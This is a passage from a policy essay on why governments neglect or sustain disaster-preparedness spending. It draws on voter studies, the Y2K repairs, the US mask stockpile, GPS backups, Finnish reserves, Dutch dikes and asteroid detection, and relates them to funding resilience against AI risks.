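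It is easy to be generous with a hypothetical governor's budget, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. They found 12 state ballot measures between 1990 and 2022 that dealt only with preparing for natural disasters. Voters approved nine of the 11 that legislators had put on general election ballots, or 82%, compared with 75% of all measures that legislators put on those ballots over a similar period. With so few measures, two more defeats would have reduced the rate to 64%. Campaigners also put some of the measures to voters just after a disaster.

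Both studies could be right, because Gilens and colleagues told their respondents what the governor had done. In a real election, voters see relief arrive after a flood, but few know whether anyone has strengthened a levee. Gasper and Reeves (2011) similarly found that voters in presidential and governors' elections from 1970 to 2006 punished incumbents for severe weather damage but responded far more strongly to what officials did about it.

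Politicians may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who believes that has little reason to advertise a new flood wall, and voters then have no chance to reward her for it.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short concludes that voters are unlikely to punish spending on prevention if it isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain which losses it would avoid. The last condition is difficult to meet for AI because a governor can show voters a map of the streets that would flood, but nobody can draw a comparable map for loss of control.

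### Why a sensible voter might distrust the spending

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, explain neglect without assuming that voters are short-sighted or ignorant. In their mathematical model, a politician may spend on prevention because the public needs it or because it benefits her and her friends. She knows her reason, but voters can't easily check it, since the disaster may not come for years.

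A simplified example shows how this discourages spending. Let h be the share of politicians who are honest, a the chance that an honest one raises spending on prevention, and b the chance that a self-serving one does. When a voter sees spending rise, the chance that the politician is honest is

h × a / (h × a + (1 − h) × b)

Suppose 80% of politicians are honest, honest politicians raise spending 30% of the time, and self-serving ones always do. When a politician raises spending, the voter's confidence that the politician is honest falls from 80% to 55%, so honest politicians hold back. If they raise spending only 10% of the time, that confidence falls to 29%, which gives them even more reason to hold back. In Gailmard and Patty's model, voters become certain that they are getting too little protection, yet they re-elect the politicians who provide too little and would punish any who provided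 more.

The evidence that voters punish governments for spending on preparedness is weak. Healy and Malhotra estimated that this spending had a slightly negative effect on votes, but the estimate was too close to zero to show that voters penalised it. Gilens and colleagues asked people whether the risk of misspent funds was a good reason to prefer relief to preparedness, and respondents found several other reasons more persuasive. Voters might be more distrustful of spending on AI resilience, because most of them couldn't judge the equipment and some of the money might go to the companies that created the danger. An independent audit would help an honest minister by letting voters distinguish her from a self-serving one.

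### Disasters that happen once

Floods recur, so voters and officials can learn from them. Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, writes about catastrophes too rare and too large to learn from in this way. He contrasts them with the "tragedy of the commons", in which people damage something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can solve that problem after watching a few fisheries collapse.

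*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, attributes the neglect of rare catastrophes to three causes. First, people judge a danger by how easily they can recall examples, and there are none to recall (the "unavailability heuristic"). Second, concern doesn't grow in step with the number of victims, so a billion deaths don't feel a thousand times worse than a million ("mass numbing"). Third, the threat of lawsuits or lost elections restrains people less when the disaster could destroy the courts and governments that would punish them ("underdeterrence").

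Wiener thinks the best argument for acting early is that people couldn't learn from a disaster after it happened, rather than that the danger is uncertain. This argument differs from Weitzman's and distinguishes between AI threats that officials might otherwise treat alike. A ministry unsure how much AI helps hackers can start with a small budget and adjust it after each attack. It can't do that for an irreversible loss of control, although it might still learn from smaller incidents beforehand.

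### Fear and small probabilities

People can also worry far too much about an unlikely danger. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He calls this probability neglect and distinguishes it from ordinary caution in *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002). A cautious person might pay $100 to remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing $900, but she is neglecting probability if she would also pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of the same loss.

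In an experiment published in 2001, the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found that probability mattered less to people when the possible outcome was frightening. People would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would typically pay $1 and $18.

Sunstein expects people to pay more attention to probability when they can see the drawbacks of a precaution. He cites a study in which frequent flyers were less willing to accept expense and delay to reduce a small risk of an air disaster. But when nobody can assign a probability, he writes, people might do well to focus on the worst case. An official can therefore accuse voters alarmed about AI of probability neglect if she calls the threat improbable, but not if she calls it unproven, because then she has no probability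 for them to neglect.

### Four foiled attacks a day

Sunstein applied his idea to terrorism, and John Mueller and Mark Stewart later assessed whether America's response to it had been worth the money. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they estimate that by 2009 American governments were spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before the September 11, 2001 attacks. About $50 billion of that was federal security spending, $15 billion was for intelligence, and $10 billion came from states and cities.

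They then calculated how many attacks a year would justify the increase. They based the loss from each attack on the car bomb that failed to explode in Times Square in 2010. It might have killed a dozen people and done $100 million of harm, they wrote for Nieman Watchdog. They arrived at 1,667 attacks a year, more than four a day, which implies that they credited the extra spending with averting 45% of the losses.

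The result depends heavily on the size of the attack. The last two rows below repeat the calculation with losses roughly equal to common estimates for September 11 and with an invented figure for a nuclear bomb in a large city.

| Loss from each attack | Attacks needed to justify $75 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $100 million | 1,667 a year |
| $1 billion | 167 a year |
| $200 billion | One every 14 months |
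| $5 trillion | One every 30 years |

A defender of the spending could therefore call it insurance against a nuclear bomb, the bottom row of the table. Mueller and Stewart reply that most of the money went toward protection from much smaller attacks, such as explosions set off by amateurs. If they are right, the spending would have averted far less than 45% of the harm from a nuclear bomb, and the bomb would have to be correspondingly more likely to justify the spending.

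A defender could also argue that there were few attacks because the security worked. That is hard to rule out for a handful of large plots, but it is much less plausible that security prevented four bombings a day, since attacks were nowhere near that frequent before 2001 either. They might also count the fear and lost business that follow an attack. These harms can be large, but Mueller and Stewart would blame the government for some of them, because they think avoiding overreaction is by far the cheapest form of counter-terrorism.

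Poor risk assessment contributed to the spending, as did voters' fear. The Department of Homeland Security often scored a target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the damage an attack would do, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A target that nobody would attack could therefore score higher (80) than one that terrorists were certain to attack (70). Mueller and Stewart found only one published estimate of how much any of the department's measures reduced risk. With so little information, the department would have struggled to spend well even without political pressure.

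### Panic and neglect

A country can neglect familiar threats while overspending on a frightening one. In Healy and Malhotra's figures, which cover the three years before each election, American spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. If grants to fire departments are included, most of them for terrorism preparedness, spending rose to $3.55 per person.

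The two can also alternate. Sunstein notes that the share of people with earthquake insurance rises sharply after an earthquake, then declines steadily as memories fade, although the ground is still moving. Public health officials describe a similar cycle of panic and neglect in spending on epidemics. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress greatly expanded the grants that help state and local health departments prepare for emergencies. These are approximate amounts for the main programme:

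| Fiscal year | Grants | In 2002 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | $940 million |
| 2014 | $640 million | $490 million |
| 2020 | $675 million | $470 million |
| 2025 | $735 million | $410 million |

Adjusted for inflation, the grants fell by about 5% a year until 2014, and Covid-19 didn't reverse the decline. Between 2020 and 2025 they rose by 9% while prices rose by nearly a quarter. In those years Congress instead spent heavily on epidemics through emergency laws, as it had with about $7.7 billion for swine flu in 2009 and $5.4 billion for Ebola in 2014. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic, and Congress provided little of it. President Trump's budget for 2026 proposed ending the state and local grants.

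Panic produced large emergency sums but did little for the yearly grants that pay for permanent staff. This is wasteful even if the total is about right, because a health department can't hire epidemiologists for the two years when money is plentiful and expect to rehire them ten years later. But the decline alone doesn't prove neglect, since Congress may have given too much in 2002, when it feared more anthrax, and then corrected the mistake.

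Public opinion moved in the same direction. When Gilens and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023, support for more spending on prevention had fallen by 6.6 points since 2021, more than twice the fall in support for more spending on relief. Support for prevention remained high, and most people still put it first.

Counter-terrorism doesn't fit so well into the cycle in which budgets shrink as time passes without a disaster. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, the extra federal spending averaged about $36 billion a year over the decade after the 2001 attacks and was $50 billion in 2009, so it was still growing, or at least hadn't fallen back, eight years later. By then it supported a new department with many employees and contractors.

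### The year-2000 repairs

A protective measure that works can look unnecessary, because people see its cost but not the disaster it prevented. This is often called the prevention paradox, though the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose used the phrase to mean that a measure which greatly benefits a population may do little for each person in it.

The standard example is the year-2000 bug. Programmers had saved computer memory by storing years as two digits, so on January 1, 2000 many systems would have read "00" as 1900. Banks could have miscalculated interest, and control systems could have shut down. The US Commerce Department estimated that Americans would spend about $100 billion on repairs, of which the federal government paid roughly $8.5 billion. Worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion.

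Very little happened when the year 2000 arrived. The Pentagon lost some of its ability to process satellite intelligence for a few days. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome. There were no long blackouts or bank collapses, and many people concluded that the Y2K repairs had been a waste.

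The quiet start to 2000 doesn't show whether the Y2K repairs were needed, since people would expect it both if the repairs had worked and if the danger had been small. Sceptics such as the Australian economist John Quiggin therefore looked at countries and organisations that had done little to prepare. Italy and Russia started late and spent much less than the United States, and many small businesses and schools did almost nothing, yet few of them had serious trouble.

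Defenders of the repairs reply that Russia depended less on computers, and that countries which started late could copy solutions others had already paid for. Much of their software also came from foreign companies that had corrected it. Engineers had also found real faults by setting systems' clocks forward and watching them fail. Most plausibly, the work on banks and large government systems was necessary and much of the rest, particularly checking ordinary office equipment, was not. Nobody has reliably estimated how much of the $100 billion went to each.

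The episode is also a counterexample to Wiener's argument. The bug had never caused a catastrophe, but governments and companies still spent heavily to prevent one. The danger had a fixed date, which made delay hard to defend. Anyone who doubted it could test a computer, and the companies that owned the computers had their own money at risk.

### A threat without a first catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a national catastrophe, and the explanations above lead to different expectations about how governments will spend until one does.

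| Explanation | Before any catastrophe | After a frightening incident |
|---|---|---|
| Voters don't see preparedness | Little spending, unless officials publicise it | More spending on visible help for victims |
| Voters distrust those who spend on prevention | Honest politicians hold back | More spending, if the incident proves the need |
| People can't recall an example | Very little spending | More spending on threats that resemble the incident |
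| Fear crowds out probability | Too little if the threat seems dull, too much if it is vivid | Too much spending, until the fear fades |
| Successful measures look unnecessary | Cuts to whatever the government has already bought | Credit for measures that people saw working |

Sunstein's theory makes the least definite prediction, because people who neglect probability may also treat a real risk as if it didn't exist. A rogue AI is vivid enough to frighten people who have only seen one in a film, while a slow failure of hospital software probably isn't. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests using people's response to vivid threats to counter neglect, by reminding them of cases in which things went wrong. For AI, officials can point to several hacking incidents from 2026. These may help them obtain money for cybersecurity, but are unlikely to help them fund a vaccine reserve, even if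 an engineered pathogen would do far more harm.

Officials could also test for failures in advance, as the engineers who set the clocks forward did. A hospital that depends on AI to schedule operations could switch it off for a weekend, with extra staff on duty, and record what stopped working. Voters could then see the effects, and the finance ministry could estimate the costs, without waiting for a disaster. No weekend test can show what would happen if people permanently lost control of an AI system, so a ministry preparing for that would still have to argue for funding without test results, or wait until an incident caused enough alarm to secure it.

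## Why some stockpiles and backups lapsed and others lasted

Alarm about a threat can lead governments to fund a stockpile, but someone has to maintain it after the alarm fades. From 2006, fear of bird flu led both the US government and California to buy masks and other emergency supplies. By the time Covid-19 arrived, the federal government had used most of its best masks without replacing them, and California had broken up its reserve.

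Other protective programmes have kept going through decades of little use. Finland stores grain and fuel for a crisis, the Dutch build dikes against storms that may not come for thousands of years, and NASA searches for asteroids that might hit Earth. A ministry that wanted an AI backup to survive ten years without a crisis would need to know what these three programmes had that the American reserves lacked.

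### Masks that nobody replaced

The Strategic National Stockpile is a US government reserve of medicines and equipment for states and cities that run out. After Congress approved money in 2006, it acquired 104 million N95 masks, according to a New York Times article quoted on Politics Stack Exchange. It sent out 85 million of them during the 2009 swine flu pandemic, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. That would have left about 19 million. Manufacturers urged the government to restock immediately, but it never did so on any significant scale.

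*The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2023) traces the stockpile's lapse to its funding. Much of the response in 2009 was paid for with one-off emergency money. The ordinary budget stayed roughly flat after 2002 and fell overall between 2010 and 2017, while the stockpile's duties grew. Another office in the health department bought new drugs and vaccines against anthrax, smallpox and radiation, but the stockpile had to store them and replace them when they expired, which left less money for everything else. Until 2018 the stockpile also belonged to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the stockpile's managers said they couldn't request more without taking money from other CDC programmes.

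By 2020 the stockpile's budget was about $600 million a year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020). Its managers paid for warehouses, staff and security first. In spending the rest, they favoured drugs that nobody could buy quickly in an emergency over masks, which hospitals could normally order from a supplier. This rule makes sense for a chemical attack on one city but fails in a pandemic, when hospitals worldwide order masks at once, as French officials also discovered.

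In August 2019 federal and state officials rehearsed an influenza pandemic and found that foreign suppliers would keep masks for their own citizens, but the report on the exercise came out in January 2020, too late to act on. The expert group that recommended purchases hadn't met since 2018 because the department was reorganising it, and the stockpile's last annual review dated from 2016. GAO, Congress's auditor, later found that officials also hadn't completed the reviews meant to guide purchases for fiscal years 2020 to 2022.

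Between March 11 and March 24, 2020, the stockpile shipped 90% of its relevant supplies, including about 12 million N95s and 30 million other masks. Biesecker (2020) reported in *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* that almost nothing was left two weeks later. The inspectors thought the staff had distributed the supplies well, but there weren't enough to distribute. The 12 million N95s amounted to less than one for each American health worker.

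Restocking would have helped less than critics sometimes suggest. Health officials estimated in 2020 that a severe pandemic would require 3.5 billion N95s in a year, a rate at which even the original 104 million would have lasted only 11 days. But hospitals badly needed the extra days of supply, and replacing the missing 85 million masks at about a dollar each would have cost roughly a seventh of the stockpile's budget for one year.

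The same managers kept buying anthrax vaccine throughout this period. According to a 2021 New York Times investigation, one company's anthrax vaccines took nearly half the stockpile's budget for most of the previous decade. Nobody had shown that a large anthrax attack was more likely than a pandemic. But the government was the company's main customer, so the company lobbied hard to keep the contracts. Mask makers had plenty of other buyers and much less reason to lobby for stockpile contracts.

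The stockpile later recovered. A senior health official told the Senate that it held 35 times as many N95s as at the start of the pandemic, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Strategic National Stockpile now far better equipped, US official says*. Coronavirus relief laws paid for the masks, so the funding was again temporary. An N95 typically has a shelf life of about five years, so the masks bought in 2020 and 2021 are already due for replacement. The inspectors recommended higher annual funding, and the office that runs the stockpile agreed, but it can only ask Congress for the money.

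### California's unused hospitals

In 2006 the California Department of Finance proposed buying mobile hospitals, 3.7 million courses of antiviral drugs, and enough ventilators to double the state's supply. California bought three 200-bed hospitals for $18.3 million, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. They were part of a $166.5 million reserve, which a guide at one of the warehouses compared to an insurance policy, ABC7 News reported. CalMatters lists 50 million N95 masks and 2,400 portable ventilators among the planned supplies.

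Five years later a new governor, Jerry Brown, faced a $26 billion deficit and cut the $1.7 million that paid to refresh the hospitals' supplies and keep workers ready to set them up. The cut reduced the deficit by about one part in 15,000. The state had never used the hospitals, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020).

This cut is hard to defend on the figures. If California needed the hospitals only once in 50 years, the upkeep would come to $85 million between emergencies. If a life is valued at $10 million, the 600 beds would have to save nine people to be worth it. The beds would also need doctors and nurses, who are scarce in a pandemic, so the case is better for an earthquake. In *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'* (2011), state assembly member Bonnie Lowenthal asked for a close look at what the recession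 had done to disaster preparedness, so that people wouldn't find out too late.

California gave some of the equipment to the National Guard and local agencies and lost track of much of the rest, according to the Hoover Institution. The masks expired. Hoover asks why California didn't restore the reserve when state revenue recovered. One reason may be that $1.7 million was no longer enough to restore it. A governor would have had to buy much of it again, with no emergency to justify the expense.

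### The missing backup for GPS

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American satellites whose signals let receivers work out their location and the exact time. Ships use it to navigate, and phone networks and power grids use its clock. The signals are faint when they reach the ground, so a cheap transmitter can drown them out.

The United States once had an alternative to GPS in Loran-C, a network of powerful radio transmitters on land. By 2009 few people used it, and President Obama called it obsolete. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), Congress allowed the government to close it if the Coast Guard certified that closure wouldn't harm safety at sea and the Department of Homeland Security certified that the country didn't need Loran-C as a backup for GPS. Both did, and the shutdown began on February 8, 2010. The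 Coast Guard said that running the system was no longer a prudent use of taxpayers' money (DVIDS, *Coast Guard terminates LORAN-C signal*).

The government expected to save $190 million over five years by closing the Loran network. FPRI's *Avoiding a Homeland Security Error That Could Leave the U.S. Flying Blind* (2010) disputed that figure because the estimate excluded demolition costs, and called Loran "an orphan". The Coast Guard paid for the network, but much of the benefit of a GPS backup would have gone to phone companies, banks and electricity users.

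A House committee returned to the subject in 2014, according to the government's legislative history, *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. In 2018 Congress passed a law requiring the transportation secretary to set up a backup for GPS timing, "subject to the availability of appropriations". That condition has mattered more than the requirement. No administration has requested money to build the system, according to RNT Foundation's *DOT must establish a terrestrial backup for GPS* (2026). The foundation, which campaigns for a backup, understands that every president's budget since 2018 has included a request to repeal the law.

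Congress has meanwhile paid for research. It provided $15 million for 2022. In GPS World's *GPS backup funding continues Trump's admire-the-problem approach* (2022), the foundation's president dismissed this as money to "admire" the problem. A Senate Appropriations Committee bill for 2026 included $3 million for demonstrations. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 still described the system as "unimplemented".

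### Whether the backup was worth buying

The neglect looks less foolish in light of *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability* (Mason, Bonomo and colleagues, 2021), a RAND study for the Department of Homeland Security. The study estimates what a nationwide GPS failure would cost each part of the economy per day, allowing for existing backups and the ways people would adapt. Financial firms would lose only about $9 million a day, since traders already keep accurate clocks, while port operations would lose $229 million. The total across all sectors is $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion a day, although the study's summary puts it at tens to hundreds of millions.

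No backup would prevent all of that loss. The main natural threat in the study is an extreme solar storm, which might disrupt satellite signals for three days about once a century. The last column shows the savings spread over time.

| Backup | Loss averted in a three-day storm | Average saving per decade |
|---|---|---|
| Ground signal for timing only | $54 million | $5 million |
| eLoran, a modern Loran that gives position and time | $432 million | $43 million |
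| Radio beacons in cities | $804–987 million | $80–99 million |

A GPS backup with wide coverage would cost from hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars, with timing-only systems at the lower end. Even the cheapest would pay for itself only if the country lost GPS for about one day every year, which is more than 30 times the outage time the solar storms would cause.

Mason and colleagues also considered criminals or terrorists jamming GPS in a city, but their study is inconsistent about how many attacks would justify a backup. The summary gives more than a hundred a decade for the cheaper systems, while the final chapter gives about twenty. No such attacks had occurred, so the discrepancy doesn't affect their conclusion that a government-funded backup "appears unwarranted at this time".

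Their figures also support closing Loran-C, which cost about $38 million a year. If it had worked as well as eLoran, it would have saved $144 million for each day without GPS. It would have needed one such day every four years to pay for itself. As a backup during solar storms alone, it would have been worth an average of about $4 million a year. Someone who wants to spend in proportion to likelihood could therefore approve of the closure, so letting this backup lapse was not necessarily a mistake.

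The calculation has weaknesses. It assumes that every industry keeps its existing backups, but sailors are using paper charts less because they are losing the skills, according to gCaptain's *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*. It also gives little weight to a war in which an enemy destroys the satellites, which Mason and colleagues consider implausible. People who favour insurance would say that such a war is the main reason to have a backup.

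Readers drew opposite conclusions from RAND's study of GPS backups. The Department of Homeland Security cited it in the *Report on Positioning, Navigation* when recommending that users deal with temporary outages themselves. The trade magazine GPS World ran the headline "RAND federal investment in timing network for GPS backup likely worthwhile". The study gives that headline some support, since it includes a timing-only backup among four measures that are cost-effective or nearly so. The magazine also questioned whether cost-benefit analysis was the right method. According to Inside GNSS, the Department of Transportation distanced itself from the study.

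### Britain changes its mind

From October 2014, the lighthouse authorities of Britain and Ireland ran a prototype of eLoran, a radio backup for satellite navigation, using one British transmitter and eight in other European countries. France and Norway switched off their transmitters at the end of 2015, and the remaining signals were too few to navigate by, according to Irish Lights' *eLORAN Trial Discontinued* (2015). Britain had been willing to continue, but its backup depended on transmitters that other governments funded.

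Ten years later the British government decided to build its own eLoran system. Its *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on* announced £155 million in November 2025, including £71 million to begin the national programme. The minister responsible was Patrick Vallance, who as chief scientific adviser had complained about the two-year outlook in the national risk assessment. A government procurement notice sets a target of first service by the start of 2028, and GovCon Exec gives 2030 for full service. Most of the remaining money is for a network of precise clocks. The network's next contract is listed in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *National Timing Centre (NTC) Delivery Programme 2* (2026). France is joining the eLoran project, according to Inside GNSS's *UK Invests £180 Million in National Timing Centre to Back Up GNSS*.

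Evidence seems to have played a part in Britain's decision. Ministers pointed to the war in Ukraine, which had shown how easily an enemy could interfere with satellite signals. They also had an estimate that a single day without satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion. Relative to the size of the economy, that is more than ten times RAND's estimate for the United States, whose economy is about eight times as large as Britain's. The two governments made opposite decisions partly because their analysts disagreed about how well people would cope without GPS, and neither country has had a national outage that could settle the question.

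### Finland's levy

Finland fought the Soviet Union twice between 1939 and 1944, and its trade depends on ships that an enemy could stop. A 1992 law set up its present stockpiling system. The National Emergency Supply Agency holds grain, fuel, medical supplies and other goods, and pays for them from a fund outside the annual state budget. A small charge on energy finances the fund. The charge was long set at 0.68 cents per litre of petrol and 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity, and has raised roughly €40 million to €50 million a year, or about €8 a person.

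When California stopped maintaining its hospitals, the $1.7 million it saved helped balance that year's budget. A Finnish finance minister would gain little from similar neglect, because if the agency stopped replacing grain, the money would stay in the fund. Parliament could change the law to take the money, but it would have to do so openly.

Companies also have duties. Importers of fuel and medicines must keep minimum stocks, and more than a thousand firms take part in the agency's planning groups for food, transport, energy and other sectors. Companies would notice quickly if the agency stopped doing its share.

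Finland's grain reserve, which has a target of at least six months' consumption, is also easier to keep fresh than a reserve of masks. An agency can avoid waste by selling its oldest stock for ordinary use and buying new stock to replace it, provided that

ordinary yearly use ≥ size of the reserve / shelf life

If grain keeps for three years, an agency with a six-month reserve has to sell a sixth of the country's yearly consumption each year, which mills can easily absorb. With a reserve of 3.5 billion masks that last five years, hospitals and factories would have to take 700 million a year, probably far more than they need in normal times. Vaccines against rare diseases have no ordinary users, so whoever holds the reserve has to throw away expired doses and buy more.

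In March 2020 the agency began sending its masks to Finnish hospitals while other European countries were still searching for supplies. Some of the masks were years old, but tests showed that they still worked. The agency then needed more. Masks from its first large delivery from China failed the standard for hospital use, and it had agreed to pay about €10 million through intermediaries with no record in medical supplies. Its chief executive resigned in April.

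Secure funding gave Finland a useful reserve, but it didn't make the agency that manages the reserve good at buying in a crisis. Outsiders also can't judge the reserve properly in quiet years, because the agency keeps the size and location of many of its stocks secret.

### The best height for a dike

On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm broke through dikes in the south-west of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned for years that the dikes were too low. The government appointed a commission to decide how high to build them, and in 1956 the mathematician David van Dantzig published a way to calculate the height.

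Raising a dike by x metres costs money now and makes floods rarer for ever. Let k be the cost of each metre, P₀ the present yearly chance of a flood, V the damage a flood would do, r the discount rate, and α a measure of how quickly the chance of a flood falls as the dike gets higher. Leaving out fixed costs and economic growth, the total cost is

kx + P₀Ve^(−αx) / r

The first term is the price of the extra height, and the second is the present value of all the flood losses still to be expected. The total is smallest when

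x = (1/α) × ln(αP₀V / rk)

At that height, the yearly interest on the cost of raising the dike slightly further equals the yearly flood damage this would prevent. In an invented example, floods would do €20 billion of damage, each extra metre of dike costs €500 million and makes floods ten times rarer, and the discount rate is 4%.

| Metres added | Yearly chance of a flood | Cost of raising the dike | Expected flood losses | Total |
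|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | €0 | €5,000 million | €5,000 million |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | €500 million | €500 million | €1,000 million |
| 1.36 | 1 in 2,300 | €680 million | €220 million | €900 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | €1,000 million | €50 million | €1,050 million |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | €1,500 million | €5 million | €1,505 million |

Large errors in the estimates have a limited effect on the best height for a dike. If the present chance of a flood were ten times higher, the best dike would be one metre taller and cost €500 million more. If the damage were twice as large, it would be only 30 centimetres taller. But a tenfold error in estimating the risk from AI can reverse the decision to buy a resilience measure, partly because nobody can buy protection against AI in increments with known effects.

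Van Dantzig's method gave a target of about one flood in 125,000 years for the centre of Holland. The commission instead told engineers to design for a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring each year, partly because a good dike doesn't collapse as soon as the water reaches that level. Both figures were less certain than they look, because tide gauges had provided less than a century of reliable records and the probability was mostly extrapolated rather than measured.

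Parliament put such standards into law in 1996. Since 2017 the law has set a permitted yearly chance of flooding for each stretch of the main defences, mostly between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000. The aim is that by 2050 nobody living behind a dike will have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood each year. The authorities must test the dikes regularly against the standards, so if maintenance is cut, a dike will eventually fail a test.

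A national Delta Fund, created under a 2012 law, provides more than €1 billion a year for water safety and supply and lets planners commit money many years ahead. The government pays half the cost of strengthening the dikes, and 21 regional water boards together pay the other half. The boards date back to the Middle Ages, hold elections and collect their own taxes. They also pump water out of areas below sea level every day. If the pumping failed, streets would flood after ordinary rain and residents would soon complain to the board.

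The Dutch system still has serious gaps. In the 2011 national assessment, about a third of the main flood defences failed to meet the standard. A peat dike at Wilnis dried out and gave way in the summer of 2003, when people were worried about drought. In July 2021, smaller rivers in Limburg flooded and caused hundreds of millions of euros in damage.

Even the best-known storm barrier, the Maeslant barrier near Rotterdam, had problems that only careful testing could reveal. It opened in 1997 and has gates that swing across the shipping channel in a storm. Its designers aimed for at most one failure in 1,000 closures, but engineers later estimated that the rate was closer to one in ten. They had to improve the equipment and procedures to bring it down to about one in 100. High water didn't trigger an automatic closure until December 2023, 26 years after the barrier opened, so without yearly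 practice closures the staff would have had little idea whether it worked.

### Searching for asteroids

An asteroid at least 140 metres across hits the Earth about once every 20,000 years. That would get the lowest likelihood score on the UK's risk scale, but the United States has spent money on the problem for decades, with broad support in Congress.

Interest in finding asteroids grew after a comet struck Jupiter in 1994 and left marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. In 1998 NASA accepted a goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across, which could cause a global catastrophe, and it reached the goal about 12 years later. In 2005 Congress also required NASA to find 90% of those at least 140 metres across by the end of 2020. NASA missed that deadline, having found fewer than half.

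NASA's search for dangerous asteroids depends on yearly appropriations and has no protected fund. It cost about $4 million in 2009 and $40 million in 2014, the year after an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. NASA then paid about $325 million for DART, a spacecraft that it deliberately crashed into the small asteroid Dimorphos in September 2022. Dimorphos orbits a larger asteroid, so astronomers could measure the effect from Earth. NASA had defined success as shortening the orbit by at least 73 seconds, and the collision shortened it by about 32 minutes.

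The warning system had a useful test in December 2024, when a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across and large enough to devastate a city. By February 18, 2025, NASA had put the chance of the asteroid hitting the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%. Within about a week, further observations had lowered that estimate almost to zero. Astronomers continued to watch the asteroid because it had about a 4% chance of hitting the Moon.

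The chance rose before it fell because of the way astronomers calculate it. They can place the asteroid's future position only within a long band. If the Earth lies in a band 100 Earth-widths long, the chance of a collision is roughly 1%. When better observations shrink the band to 30 Earth-widths and the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to about 3%. The next observations will usually leave the Earth outside the band, and the chance then falls.

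This makes asteroids an unusually good subject for public spending. Finding an asteroid usually shows that it will miss Earth, and that result remains valid because the asteroid stays on its orbit. The survey therefore removes much of the uncertainty, and everyone can see how many asteroids remain to be found. AI companies and governments can also look for dangerous behaviour before an emergency, but a model that passes a test today may behave differently after an update.

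NASA has still treated the work as something it can postpone. Its 2023 budget request delayed NEO Surveyor, a space telescope meant to find the missing asteroids, by about two years to pay for other missions. The project's approved cost is now $1.2 billion. The United States also has no spacecraft standing by to deflect an asteroid, so the method DART demonstrated could work only with years of warning.

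The search for dangerous asteroids does have supporters, however. When the White House proposed cutting NASA's science budget by nearly half for 2026, it kept NEO Surveyor, a planned space telescope for finding them. Astronomers, research centres and the Planetary Society, a membership group, campaigned against the wider cuts, and Congress rejected most of them in January 2026.

### What the lasting programmes share

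The table compares five possible reasons for a programme's survival. California has its own row because the state and federal governments made separate decisions.

| Programme | Protected money | Legal duty | Measured probability | Use in normal times | Group that would notice a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stockpile's masks | No | To keep a stockpile, with no set number of masks | Roughly, from past pandemics | None | Mask makers, who had other customers |
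| California's reserve | No | None apparent | Roughly, for earthquakes | None | Very few people |
| US backup for GPS | No | Yes, if Congress provides money | Roughly for solar storms, not for war | Very little by 2010 | A small campaign |
| Finland's reserves | Yes | Yes | No | Grain and fuel return to the market | Companies in the system |
| Dutch dikes | Yes | Yes, with numbers | Yes, by extrapolation | Daily water control | Water boards and residents |
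| Asteroid search | No | Yes, with a missed deadline | Yes | Astronomy | Scientists and enthusiasts |

Neither legal duties nor measured probabilities explain why some programmes lasted and others didn't. American law requires a GPS backup, but nobody has built one. Finland has kept its reserves for decades without a reliable estimate of the chance of war, while RAND's estimates helped the argument against a GPS backup. Protected funding helped in Finland and the Netherlands, but the asteroid search survived without it.

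The last two columns best match which programmes lasted. All three lasting programmes do something useful in normal times, and each has an organised group with its own reasons to defend it. The anthrax vaccine suggests that the group may matter more. The vaccine had almost no use in normal times and drew on the same budget as the masks, but its manufacturer noticed every proposed cut. It also shows that a group defending one purchase can take money from a better one.

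These reasons could also explain why voters' indifference to preparedness does less harm in some places than in others. Dutch voters, for example, can care whether the pumps work this winter without thinking about a storm that comes once in 10,000 years.

### How much six programmes can show

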